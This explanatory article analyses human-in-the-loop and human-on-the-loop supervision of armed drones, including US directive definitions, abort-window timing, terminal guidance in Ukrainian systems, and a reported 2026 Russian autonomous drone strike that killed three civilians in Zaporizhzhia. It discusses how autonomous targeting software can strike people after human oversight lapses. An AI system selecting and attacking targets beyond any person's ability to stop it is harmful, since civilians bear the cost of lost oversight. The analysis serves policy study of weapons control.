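# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control of lethal drones, and the loss of judgement during a strike

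## Three ways of supervising a drone strike

Armed drones are uncrewed aircraft that carry weapons or are themselves the weapon. Soldiers, lawyers and campaigners describe three broad ways of supervising them. With a human in the loop, a person approves each attack before it happens. With a human on the loop, the drone attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, people launch the drone and have no further say. The "loop" is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that ends in an attack.

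Between the decision to attack and the impact, civilians may walk into view, or the vehicle on the screen may turn out to be an ambulance. Someone who is still watching can use in-the-moment judgement, which means assessing during the strike whether it should go ahead. Critics of autonomous weapons argue that this is impossible in a pre-programmed engagement, an attack that runs under target descriptions and limits fixed before launch. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a 2018 US government white paper focused instead on the potential benefits of automation, arguing that automating the identification and engagement of targets can make strikes more accurate and less dangerous to civilians.

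### The steps of a strike

A strike on an army truck parked at a farm involves six steps. First, somebody has to find the truck, usually when a camera or radar picks up an object of interest. Then a person or a program has to identify it as an enemy truck and not the farmer's, and should also notice anybody standing nearby. Tracking keeps the truck's position current while it sits or drives. The fourth step is to decide whether an attack is lawful and worthwhile, which weapon to use, and when to strike. The attack runs from launch to impact, which can take seconds, or much longer if a drone has far to fly. Afterwards somebody assesses the result and may order a second strike. US forces use nearly the same steps, which they call find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

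The steps in this sequence can overlap in practice. Identification and tracking can continue during the attack if a person or machine is still watching, and only this overlap makes a late change of mind possible.

A reusable armed drone such as the American Reaper carries missiles, and a crew on the ground flies it and fires them. A loitering munition is an explosive drone that circles an area until it or its operator finds a target, then dives on it. Operators of both types depend on a data link, which carries video to the operator and commands to the drone by radio, satellite or optical fibre. Many drones also have terminal guidance, software that steers the aircraft through the last part of its flight, usually after an operator has marked the target on a screen.

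People and software can divide these steps at almost any point. Software may find, identify and track the truck and leave the decision to a person, or a person may do all of that and leave only the last stretch of flying to the software. Calling a drone "autonomous" therefore means little unless the speaker names the step. The three arrangements concern one step, the decision to attack a specific target.

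### Approval and veto

The arrangements differ in who or what picks the specific target (a particular truck, rather than trucks in general) and in what happens if the person supervising does nothing.

With a human in the loop, a person picks the target or confirms one that the software has proposed, and the drone does not attack without that person's approval. If the operator faints, stops paying attention or cannot decide, the attack does not happen. With a human on the loop, the system picks the target and attacks unless the operator vetoes the strike, so the same lapse can allow an attack that nobody wanted. With a human out of the loop, the system picks the target and nobody has a way to object.

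The loop vocabulary is older than armed drones. In *The End of the Loop*, Jason DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer who wants the Pentagon to drop it, cites an early use in a review of artificial intelligence that M. J. Pedelty completed for NASA in 1965. Pedelty sorted control systems roughly into those with a human in the loop and those without. In engineering, a loop is a cycle of measuring and correcting, as when a thermostat reads the temperature and turns the heating on or off. Once computers could run such loops by themselves, engineers called the person's remaining role supervisory control. Thomas Sheridan of MIT, who wrote much of the theory, described operators who program a computer from time to time and receive information from it continually, while the computer runs the process.

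Supervisory control can work through management by consent, in which the machine acts only after the person agrees, or management by exception, in which it acts unless the person objects. Management by exception is attractive because it is faster and lets one supervisor cover more machines, since silence counts as a yes. Both reasons have also been applied to weapons. DiNapoli quotes General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the North American air defence command, who told a Senate committee in 2020 that the military had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop to operate "at the speed of relevance".

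By then the three-way version had been in use for years. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic wrote *Losing Humanity* (2012) to argue for a ban, and writers still cite its definitions. An in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only with a human command. An on-the-loop weapon can do both under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon can do both without any human input or interaction. The report also quoted a US Air Force forecast that people would increasingly be on the loop, "monitoring the execution of certain decisions".

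Its examples came mostly from missile defence, where the targets are rockets and shells, but the same forms of supervision apply to drones. Israel's Iron Dome detects an incoming rocket and sends a recommended response to an operator, who must decide almost at once whether to order it to fire. This is supervision by approval, so the system does not intercept the rocket if the operator does nothing. Germany's Mantis system detects and engages targets automatically, and the operator "only has to monitor". Human Rights Watch could not establish whether monitoring included the power to override. If it did not, the human was out of the loop despite watching the system.

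### The American categories

The Pentagon issued its first policy on the subject on 21 November 2012, two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared, and with different words for much the same things. The 2023 version is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known by its number, Directive 3000.09. Its glossary contains three relevant terms:

- A **semi-autonomous weapon system** is one that, after activation, is "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.
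- An **autonomous weapon system** can, after activation, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** is an autonomous one whose design lets operators step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.

Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) matched the earlier version of these terms to the organization's own, and the Congressional Research Service made the same match in 2026.

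| | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the specific target | A person, or software subject to a person's approval | The system | The system |
| If the person does nothing | No attack | The attack goes ahead | The attack goes ahead |
| The person's power after activation | Approval | Veto | None |
| Engineering term | Management by consent | Management by exception | Full automation |
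| Closest US category | Semi-autonomous | Operator-supervised autonomous | Autonomous, without supervision |

The terms do not match exactly. In the American terminology, a supervised weapon is one kind of autonomous weapon, so an official who speaks of an "autonomous weapon system" may mean one with an operator watching it, ready to override it. Human Rights Watch used "fully autonomous" for weapons with no human on the loop, and also for those with so little supervision that humans are effectively out of the loop. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a drone and still disagree about whether it is autonomous. There is no internationally agreed definition either, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, sees the same lack of agreement behind the Pentagon's own push to put AI into weapons.

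As the Congressional Research Service points out, the categories rest mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. They don't measure the machine's sophistication, so a crude weapon that homes on the first hot engine it senses, with no operator having chosen that engine, is autonomous, while a drone with much better recognition software that waits for an operator's approval is semi-autonomous. The directive doesn't cover munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided ones, so some of the most closely controlled weapons have no category.

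The directive's requirements for commanders are separate from how it classifies weapons. The policy around it is changing. A January instruction from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth implied that the department would reassess earlier restraints on AI, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

### Three hard cases

**A list approved hours earlier.** At six in the morning an officer approves attacks on eight trucks, each with a photograph and a position. The drones reach them at noon. Under the US glossary this is a semi-autonomous attack, because an operator selected each target, and the definition sets no limit on the time between selection and attack. (The directive does require weapons to keep to a timeframe that matches the operator's intentions, but those intentions could well span a morning.)

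If the officer does nothing before six, the attack cannot happen, but once the officer has approved the list at six, it goes ahead unless someone stops it. If the officer can still recall the drones, the approval has turned a consent arrangement into a veto; if not, nobody can stop the attack. The officer's choice of trucks may be as sound at noon as it was at dawn, but the approval could not take into account who would be standing beside them by then. Brian Burridge, a British air chief marshal whom DiNapoli quotes, described an expectation under the law of armed conflict that the human at the end of the delivery chain "makes the last assessment". The officer did make the last assessment here, but six hours before the strike.

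An operator watches a truck through the drone's camera, marks it as the target, and sends the drone down. Halfway through the dive, the link is lost and the picture freezes. The terminal guidance continues, and the drone hits the truck.

This too is semi-autonomous. The US Department of Defense's glossary explicitly allows software to home in on a target, provided that the operator keeps control over the decision to select it. The category also includes "fire and forget" munitions, some of which search for their target only after launch. With these, the operator relies on tactics to make it as likely as possible that nothing except the chosen target is in the area the weapon's sensor searches when it switches on. A weapon can therefore count as semi-autonomous even if nobody can call it back and there is some chance that it will find the wrong target.

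On the two questions, the operator picked the target and, until the picture froze, could perhaps have called the drone off. After that, nothing the operator did could affect the strike. The drone might instead have flown home, circled or destroyed itself, but only if someone had programmed that response to a lost link beforehand. A supervised autonomous drone that loses its link also goes from having a human on the loop to having one out of it. Its category stays the same because the definitions depend on what a weapon's makers designed it to do, rather than on its condition at a given moment in flight.

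**A drone that looks for a type of target** An officer releases a loitering munition over ten square kilometres of countryside to attack any truck of a certain model. The munition's software compares images from its camera with a target profile, a stored description of what to treat as a target.

It is unclear whether the officer's order counts as selecting the target, and former officials disagree about whether giving such an order puts a person in the loop. James Baker, in a book that DiNapoli discusses, argues that a person is always in the loop in some way, since a person writes the code and chooses to deploy the machine. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, regards someone who gives only the initial order as out of the loop. Baker's usage would put a human in the loop of every weapon ever launched, so the term could not be used to tell them apart.

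The 2023 US directive defines a "specific target group" as a discrete set, such as a particular formation of tanks, so a particular model of tank does not qualify. The officer has named a type, which makes the munition an autonomous weapon system, and an operator-supervised one if a working link lets someone watch and stop it. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original directive, says the phrase caused considerable confusion while it was undefined. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), he calls the new definition the most significant clarification in the text.

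The definition still allows software to do a good deal in a semi-autonomous weapon. An operator who selects a particular column of tanks has selected a specific target group, and the software may then determine which tank to hit, by ranking them in order of priority, and when to fire.

Although the weapon is labelled autonomous, the officer exercised judgement about the area, the type of truck and the likelihood of civilians being present. A separate briefing by the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the "human judgment" required by US policy can consist of assessing the operational environment and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. The officer made this judgement about a place and a period, before anyone had seen the particular truck.

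A small software change would alter the type of human supervision for the same munition. If the munition sends a picture of each truck it finds and waits for approval before attacking, a human is in the loop. If it sends the picture and attacks after ten seconds unless someone says no, a human is on the loop. The airframe, camera and target profile stay the same.

### What the label leaves out

Some weapons can already switch between these arrangements. South Korea's SGR-1, a sentry gun for the border with the North, needed a human command to fire when Human Rights Watch described it in 2012, but an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode. Scharre notes that the Aegis and Patriot air defence systems have several modes with different degrees of autonomy. A label such as "human-in-the-loop" therefore applies to a mode, and an outsider cannot tell from the hardware which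 mode a crew has chosen.

Whether a person is in or on the loop also depends on which process the observer is describing. DiNapoli illustrates this with adaptive cruise control. If the process is driving the car, the driver is in the loop, because they steer and decide when to switch the system on. If the process is keeping a safe distance from the car ahead, the same driver is on the loop, because they only watch the machine do it. A drone crew could similarly choose to describe the mission as a whole, which a person approved, rather than the final dive, which perhaps nobody did.

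The most troublesome example is the C-RAM, an American gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. A US Army publication says that a human operator certifies the target, which sounds like approval. Peter W. Singer, a writer on robotic warfare whom Human Rights Watch quotes, says that the operator has only a veto, with half a second to use it, and that few are willing to overrule what they take to be the machine's better judgement. DiNapoli reports that others consider an operator in that position to be out of the loop. The same gun has therefore been given all three labels. The accounts differ both on what the operator's button does and on whether half a second of authority counts as authority, and a better description of the button could settle only the first question.

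DiNapoli concludes that the term "in the loop" sets no minimum standard for human involvement. It covers a person who understands the picture and can change the outcome, but also one who presses "fire" every time a red light comes on. He would replace the term with "meaningful human control". That seems too hasty, because the existing definitions capture a real difference in design, which is whether an attack goes ahead when the supervisor does not respond. This determines what happens if the supervisor is distracted or the link fails before anyone has approved a target. But he is right that the label alone does not show how much control a person has. That also depends on what the person could see when deciding, how long before impact they decided, whether the link still worked, and how much time remained to stop the strike.

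Proposals for keeping a person able to intervene vary just as widely. In JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, Elliot Winter, a lecturer in international law, reports a survey of them by the legal scholar Amanda Musco Eklund. Some authors ask only for the ability to cancel, suspend or modify an attack. Others want "sufficient time for deliberation", the ability to intervene at any point, or direct control at all times. A C-RAM operator with a working override and half a second to use it would meet the first standard but not the second.

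## The last moment at which a strike can be stopped

The abort window is the time when someone can still stop or divert a strike that is already under way. It opens at launch, or when the drone begins its dive, and closes shortly before impact, at the last point where the weapon can still turn away. Drones fly more slowly than rockets, so their supervisors usually have seconds to respond, while a C-RAM operator may have only half a second, which is too short for most people to object.

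Suppose a child walks up to the army truck at the farm while a drone is flying towards it. To save the child, somebody has to see the new figure, recognise it as a child, decide to call off the strike, and get a command to the drone in time for it to turn. These steps happen one after another, so their delays add up:

> time to see + time to recognise + time to decide + time for the command to take effect < flight time left

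If the total delay between the child coming into the camera's view and the drone receiving the abort command is longer than the time left to stop the strike, the drone hits the truck, however conscientious the supervisor is. One long delay is enough to cause this, so a sharper camera doesn't help if nobody is looking at the picture, nor does an alert operator if the command arrives too late.

### Where the seconds go

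What is seen depends on where the camera points as well as on who is watching. A camera zoomed in on a truck shows little of the road leading to it, and the danger area can be much wider than the picture. Creech Air Force Base's *MQ-1 airstrike stops car bomb*, a US Air Force account, describes a Predator crew firing a Hellfire missile at a vehicle full of explosives. The missile and the explosives together produced a blast with a radius of 400 metres. Anyone within that radius would have been in danger, even if the camera did not show them.

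Recognition takes longer when the picture is bad. Many small drones in Ukraine send analogue video, which has poor resolution but is cheap and reliable, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. This study by CSIS, a Washington think tank, is based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

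The Predator strike also shows how little time there is for a second decision. The crew took just under two minutes to coordinate and decide to fire. After launch, somebody called out "25 seconds", apparently the time to impact. The vehicle was about a mile from friendly troops and would have reached them in about a minute. If a bystander had appeared while the missile was in the air, the crew would have had to weigh that person's life against the troops' lives in a fraction of the time they took to decide to fire. A crew can save time by agreeing before launch on what would make them divert the missile and where they would send it, but they can't plan for every situation.

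The command to abort then takes time to reach the drone. CSIS reports that Ukrainian pilots work with signal delays of two to three seconds. A drone flying at 25 metres per second covers 50 to 75 metres in that time and needs further distance to turn.

The flight time left is the distance to the target divided by the closing speed. A pilot chasing a vehicle from behind therefore has more time to react than one meeting it head-on from the same distance. In a hypothetical case, a drone flying at 25 metres per second starts 500 metres behind a truck moving at 15 metres per second and catches it after 50 seconds. If the truck were driving towards the drone instead, they would meet after 12.5 seconds.

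All of this holds only if the data link lasts until impact. If enemy jamming cuts it earlier, the operator can no longer abort the strike, even though the drone is still in the air.

The inequality leaves out how likely circumstances are to change. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) treats control over a projectile as depending on both the time between a person's decision and its effect and the uncertainties that could alter the outcome during that time. A thirty-second delay over an empty field may therefore be less worrying than a five-second delay outside a bus station, where people come and go.

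### Turning a weapon away in flight

Predators and Reapers carry Hellfire missiles, many of which steer toward the reflection of a laser beam that the crew, or somebody else, keeps on the target. Whoever aims the laser can divert the missile after launch by moving the beam. A researcher writing in The Conversation sat with a British Reaper crew while they killed a man on a moving motorcycle from 20,000 feet. The guidance had to follow the motorcycle until impact. A crew that can guide a missile this way can also steer it away from the target, provided that enough flight time remains. Other versions of the Hellfire guide themselves by radar after launch, so the crew cannot divert them by moving a laser.

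A diverted missile will still explode, so the crew needs empty ground within its reach, and that reach shrinks with every second. TheBlaze's *Israeli Missile Diverted Seconds to Impact* (2014) describes footage that Israel's military released during the 2014 Gaza war. The footage appears to show a missile veering away from a suspected militant after civilians enter the area mid-flight. The military chose which video to publish, so the footage is evidence that crews can divert missiles, but not of how often they do.

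A loitering munition can break off an attack and try again. The American Switchblade's "wave-off" feature lets its operator cancel an attack "within seconds of impact" and then re-engage, according to a press release from its maker, published by ASDNews as *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020). Popular Science's independent report, *Everything to know about Switchblades, the attack drones the US gave Ukraine*, also describes how the operator watches through the onboard camera and can call off a strike if the situation changes.

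The maker's phrase describes how late the command still works, but the operator must see the evidence earlier than that, by however long they take to respond. AeroVironment's *Switchblade® 600 Block 2*, a product page for a larger model, gives a sprint speed of 185 kilometres per hour, or about 51 metres per second. If the munition attacks at that speed and the operator needs ten seconds to respond, they cannot stop the strike for a child who appears when it is less than about 510 metres away.

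Even so, wave-off has an advantage over steering a missile into a field. Cancelling a missile strike uses up the missile and may let the target escape, whereas a Switchblade operator can keep the drone circling until the child leaves. The larger model can stay in the air for more than 50 minutes. An operator who loses little by cancelling should find it easier to cancel when in doubt, and so decide faster.

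The pilot of a first-person-view drone watches the view from its camera and flies it by hand into the target. The pilot can abort the strike by steering away, so the drone needs no special abort function. If the pilot took two seconds to recognise a child and decide to turn away, and the signal delay were three seconds, the pilot could still steer a drone flying at 25 metres per second away from a child who appeared about 125 metres ahead. But flying these drones by hand leaves little room for error, and a pilot struggling to keep a moving truck in the centre of a grainy picture may not notice what is happening at the edges.

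### The hand-over to terminal guidance

With terminal guidance, the pilot hands control to software for the last stretch of the flight. CSIS describes how this works in the VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system. The pilot flies the drone to the area while watching live video, with an enlarged inset for identifying targets. After finding a target and confirming it by eye, the pilot activates lock-on. The software then flies the final descent without further input, though the pilot can still make small corrections with one control stick if the link holds, for instance to hit a tank where its armour is thinnest.

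CSIS states that in Ukrainian practice operators can override autonomous functions, but its account of the VGI-9 mentions no command for abandoning the attack after lock-on, as distinct from making a small correction. It is therefore unclear whether the pilot can still abort after handing over control.

In a second system, from a company called The Fourth Law, the pilot hands over control by flipping a switch, and a red square closes around the target. One algorithm then follows the target's movement and another flies the drone, while a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. None of these tasks involves looking for people nearby, so software that does only these tasks would not turn the drone away if a child were standing next to a targeted truck.

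Ukraine tested this kind of guidance on a larger scale in September 2026. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes the trial, which the ministry ran with Brave1, the government's defence innovation cluster. Seven companies took part. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, find a moving, lightly armoured vehicle, lock on from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven passed, and the organisers recommended their systems for purchase.

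The pass mark was based on hitting the vehicle. The ministry's account mentions no attempt to call off a drone after lock-on, and no bystander or civilian car entering the scene. The ministry stresses that a human still decides whether to carry out a strike, and RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам знаходить і знищує ціль* (2026) adds, citing Brave1, that military units will decide mission by mission whether to use the function. Both statements are about the decision to begin a strike, so both could be true of a drone that nobody can stop for its last 500 metres.

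The ministry reports that successful strikes using AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of the year. According to CSIS, whose figures rest largely on what soldiers and manufacturers told it, autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. Automating the last stretch of the flight removes the pilot's judgement, but it may also prevent some accidents that harm civilians, since a drone that loses its way can come down on somebody. The figures don't show which effect is larger.

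Lock-on is also happening further from the target. Onboard software used to recognise targets at 300 metres, but can now do so at an average of one kilometre in combat and two kilometres in good conditions. At 25 metres per second, the time between lock-on and impact has grown from 12 seconds to 40 or even 80. The supervisor can use the extra time to cancel the strike only if the link works and the software accepts a cancel command; otherwise, the period in which nobody can react is several times longer than before.

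### A worked example

In this example, a drone locks on to a parked truck from 500 metres away, the minimum lock-on distance in the Ukrainian test. The other numbers are illustrative. The drone flies at 25 metres per second, so it arrives after 20 seconds. The link holds throughout, and a supervisor can cancel the attack. Once the supervisor looks at the right picture, responding takes ten seconds: three to recognise a civilian, four to decide, and three for the signal to reach the drone and the drone to turn away.

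A supervisor who watches only this drone can stop the strike with ten seconds to spare if a civilian appears at lock-on. If the civilian appears 12 seconds later, only eight seconds remain, and the supervisor needs ten. A supervisor who watches the whole flight can therefore still see a civilian too late to stop the strike. If civilians were equally likely to appear at any moment after lock-on, this supervisor could respond in time in half of cases, when the civilian appeared in the first ten seconds.

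If the same person supervises ten drones and looks at each video feed in turn for three seconds, a full round takes 30 seconds. If a civilian appears on one feed at lock-on, the supervisor has to reach that feed within ten seconds to have ten left to respond. The wait is equally likely to be anything from zero to 30 seconds, so the supervisor gets there in time in one case in three.

That figure assumes that the civilian appears at lock-on and that a glance already in progress at that moment is too short to be useful. If any part of a glance is enough, the chance rises to about 43 per cent. If the civilian is equally likely to appear at any point in the 20 seconds, the chance is one in two with a single drone and about one in twelve with ten, again ignoring glances in progress.

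| Illustrative case | Civilian appears at lock-on | Civilian appears at a random moment after lock-on |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor watches one drone | Always in time | In time in 1 case in 2 |
| Supervisor looks at ten feeds in turn | In time in 1 case in 3 | In time in about 1 case in 12 |

The drone, the software and the supervisor's legal authority are the same in both rows. In both, a human is on the loop and has a working veto over every drone. With three feeds, a round of checking them would take nine seconds, and the supervisor could still catch every civilian who appeared at lock-on.

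The example overstates the delay in one respect, since a sensible control station would bring up the picture from any drone that had just locked on. The supervisor would then have to wait only if several drones locked on at about the same time, as they may well do in a mass attack. Its other assumptions are optimistic. It assumes that the supervisor recognises every civilian and never tires, which experiments on attention give little reason to expect, and that the link lasts until impact. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres. A drone that locks on at 500 metres would reach the edge of a 300-metre zone after eight seconds, and even the supervisor with only one drone to watch needs ten seconds.

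### When approval comes before the evidence

Suppose now that the civilian appears five seconds after lock-on, with 15 seconds left. In one version of the strike, a pilot has looked at the truck and approved the attack, and the link ends at lock-on. In another, software has picked the truck and nobody is connected to the drone. In both cases the drone hits the truck, because nobody can stop it. The pilot who approved the attack may be horrified, or may learn what happened only from a reconnaissance video.

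| | Civilian in view before lock-on | Civilian appears 5 seconds after | Civilian appears 15 seconds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop: pilot approves, link ends at lock-on | Pilot can refuse | Nobody can stop it | Nobody can stop it |
| Out of the loop: software picks the target, no link | Nobody can stop it | Nobody can stop it | Nobody can stop it |
| On the loop: software picks the target, supervisor watches this drone | Supervisor can veto | Supervisor can veto | Too late |
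| In the loop: pilot approves and can cancel later | Pilot can refuse | Pilot can cancel | Too late |

The first two rows differ only in the evidence available before lock-on, but that difference is substantial. The pilot could have seen that the truck was an ambulance, or that children were already playing beside it. On 6 July 2026, Russian operators sent about six drones towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in an attack that fatally injured three people, according to a New York Times investigation recounted in Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. The drones had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator. One drone's software chose a target, most likely propane tanks, but the drone missed and struck the wall of an apartment building. Nobody could call the drones off after launch, whereas a pilot who marks a target at 500 metres loses that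 ability only for the last 20 seconds.

The ranking changes, though, for evidence that arrives after lock-on. Safety then depends on the latest point at which a person can stop the strike, so the on-the-loop drone in the third row can be safer for a late-arriving civilian than the in-the-loop drone in the first, although most people would expect the opposite from the labels. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) asks what separates on-the-loop from out-of-the-loop weapons when a person's ability to monitor and react "pales in comparison to the machine". The inequality gives a fairly exact answer. The supervisor has a real veto if they can respond within the flight time left, but if they never can, the weapon is out-of-the-loop in practice.

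The first row has a reasonable defence. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) classes last-mile autonomy as the most constrained form of AI in autonomous weapons, because the system acts within narrow parameters and deployment choices that people have already made. A drone that can travel only 500 metres towards a truck somebody has just looked at has much less opportunity to go wrong than one searching a city for propane tanks. The defence is strongest when the last stretch is short and the surroundings are empty, and it weakens when lock-on happens a kilometre or two from the target. At any distance, the pilot still has no way to respond if a child appears after lock-on.

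Designers can at least prevent an approval from resting on old evidence. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) tests this in a simulated swarm of air and ground robots, where a supervisor had to authorise each mission after the sensors confirmed a threat. Each confirmation expired after ten seconds, but the sensors could renew it, so the threat stayed valid for about 18.5 seconds after the first confirmation. The mission went ahead in every run when the supervisor took up to ten seconds to decide, and in none when the supervisor took 20. A shorter expiry time keeps the evidence fresh but leaves less time to think, so the paper recommends setting it with the expected decision time in mind. The safeguard works only before release, unless the drone keeps checking the expiry rule as it dives and can break off.

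*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) has a scoring scheme that comes closer to measuring what happens after release. It was written for software attacks, but its scale for the power to override applies easily to drones: zero if there is no way to abort, a half if aborting needs a channel that may be unavailable, and one if a designated operator can abort at any time. The Zaporizhzhia drones would get zero. A drone with terminal guidance that accepts a cancel command by radio would get a half. The scheme scores the time available to intervene separately, then adds both scores to other factors in a weighted total. This is too forgiving for drones, because a high override score can offset a low time score even when the operator has no time to abort.

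Once a strike can no longer be aborted, people can rely only on what they did beforehand. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes direct control, such as the power to override a machine's decision, from indirect control, which is the trust people can place in how the machine will perform. Every strike passes from direct to indirect control at some point, whether at launch or half a second before impact.

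The drone may still be able to act in the remaining time. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* considers a projectile that could abort its mission in response to new information, and suggests that preventing harm this way seems just. Onboard software does not have to monitor other feeds and has no signal delay, so it could in principle turn a drone away later than any supervisor could, but only if it recognised the child as well as the truck.

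## What a pre-programmed drone can take into account

Once nobody can communicate with a drone, its behaviour depends on its instructions and what its sensors detect. In a pre-programmed engagement, the main instruction is the target profile. If the drone searches by camera, this profile usually relies on an image classifier, software that has extracted patterns from many labelled pictures, such as pictures of army trucks, and compares new pictures with those patterns. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains that the computer compares camera images with examples uploaded earlier and steers the drone towards a match, but does not "understand" the situation as an operator does.

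### From a score to a target

The classifier scores each object in the picture, for instance from 0 to 1, on how closely it matches a category. Someone has set the minimum score for a target. If that minimum is 0.8, an object that scores 0.83 becomes a target and one that scores 0.79 does not.

The score measures how closely an object resembles a target, not the probability that it belongs to the enemy. An old army truck now owned by a farmer may get a very high score, and an enemy army truck under a tarpaulin may get a low one.

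A looser threshold makes the software miss fewer military targets but mistake more civilian vehicles for them. A hypothetical search area contains 10 army trucks and 200 farm lorries. With a strict threshold, the software identifies six of the army trucks and mistakes two of the lorries (1 per cent) for army trucks, so a quarter of the eight vehicles it would attack are civilian. With a looser threshold, it identifies nine army trucks but mistakes ten lorries (5 per cent) for them. More than half of the 19 vehicles it would attack are then civilian, even though it classifies 95 per cent of the lorries correctly.

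On a stretch of the front with no farm traffic, the same software would still miss some army trucks, but it would have no farm lorries to attack by mistake. Limits on area and time therefore matter a great deal in a pre-programmed engagement. They keep the drone inside a box on the map and end its search after, say, 20 minutes. Whoever draws the box uses knowledge that the classifier lacks, such as which villages are empty, and that knowledge can go out of date.

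### Which new facts can change the outcome

A new fact can change what the drone does only if the sensors detect it and the program has a rule for it. The table shows how both conditions apply to the truck at the farm.

| What happens after launch | Can the camera register it? | What the program would need | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truck drives away | Yes | A rule for following or searching again | The drone hits the empty spot |
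| A child walks up to the truck | Often | A rule to abort when people are near | The attack continues |
| Medics paint a red cross on the truck | If the marking faces the camera | A category for protected markings | The attack continues |
| The soldiers leave and the farmer takes the truck | No, if the truck looks the same | Information from outside the drone | The attack continues |
| The two armies agree a ceasefire | No | A time limit that happens to expire first | The attack continues |

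A ceasefire would not be visible through the drone's camera, but a headquarters could telephone a human supervisor to report it. A drone without a communications link has no way to receive that news.

In the first row, the software responds to new evidence quite well, and a programmer can add rules for the second and third. Critics therefore overstate their case when they claim that a pre-programmed engagement cannot respond to new evidence. It is more defensible to claim that the drone can respond only to changes that somebody anticipated and that its sensors can detect.

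### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 3 July 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (Levytska, 2026) reported a warning from Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises Ukraine's defence minister. He wrote that Russian forces had begun using an autonomous version of the Molniya, a mass-produced fixed-wing drone, in large numbers against Zaporizhzhia.

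Three days later, Russian drones attacked petrol stations there from the morning on, according to the regional governor, quoted by Irtafax. The station in the fatal strike was 14 kilometres from the front line, and air-defence officials detected no radio signals from the six or so Molniyas that operators had sent towards it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, one of them missed the propane tanks that its software had apparently selected. It failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

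Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, died in hospital. Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, also died of their injuries.

That evening RegioNews, citing the regional administration, reported two people killed and nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy. It also reported that a drone had hit the grounds of the station and damaged cars there. That does not fit a drone that missed, but another drone from the group may have done the damage. The accounts do not connect each injury to a particular drone, so only the three deaths are attributed to the drone that hit the wall.

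### What investigators found and what they inferred

The New York Times reconstructed the strike in August from the accounts of Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out their evidence point by point. Separating the physical finds from the conclusions makes this evidence easier to assess.

| What investigators reported finding | What they inferred from it |
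|---|---|
| Cameras but no antennas in the recovered drones, and no radio signals from the group | No operator was watching or steering |
| Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, a consumer product, in the wreckage | The minicomputer made the targeting decisions |
| Unencrypted images of the terrain | The drone used them to stay on course |
| Code listing the kinds of object to recognise and attack | The software chose the final target, probably propane tanks |

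The first inference is strong, because a drone without an antenna cannot receive radio commands. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026), published before the Times investigation, also describes the autonomous Molniya as carrying only a camera and an onboard computer. But The Insider rightly calls the missing antennas "one indication" of autonomy. They show that nobody was steering the drone, which would also be true if it were flying to a fixed point on a map.

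The last inference is weaker. The code shows what the software could recognise, but not what it did recognise in the final seconds of this flight. A drone could also reach a petrol station by comparing the ground with its stored images and then dive on a spot its operators had marked beforehand. Because this one hit a wall first, we can't tell from where it exploded whether it was diving on a target it had recognised or on a marked spot.

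There is also some doubt about which drone the evidence came from. Ukrainian officials showed the Times reporters two other drones with the minicomputer inside, and Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Tom's Hardware reports that investigators had modules both from this attack and from intact test drones. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own, but photographs cannot confirm how the software behaved, and the people who read the code were working for one side in the war.

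The more careful reports qualify the claim that the drone chose its targets without a human. Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) describes what "experts believe" to be the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* reports Ukraine's belief that targeting "may" now run without humans. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS went further and told the Times that this was the first documented case of civilians killed by a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. She is probably right about how the drone worked, because investigators had found similar wreckage before 6 July, and a list of objects to attack would be an odd thing to install in a drone that only flies to map coordinates.

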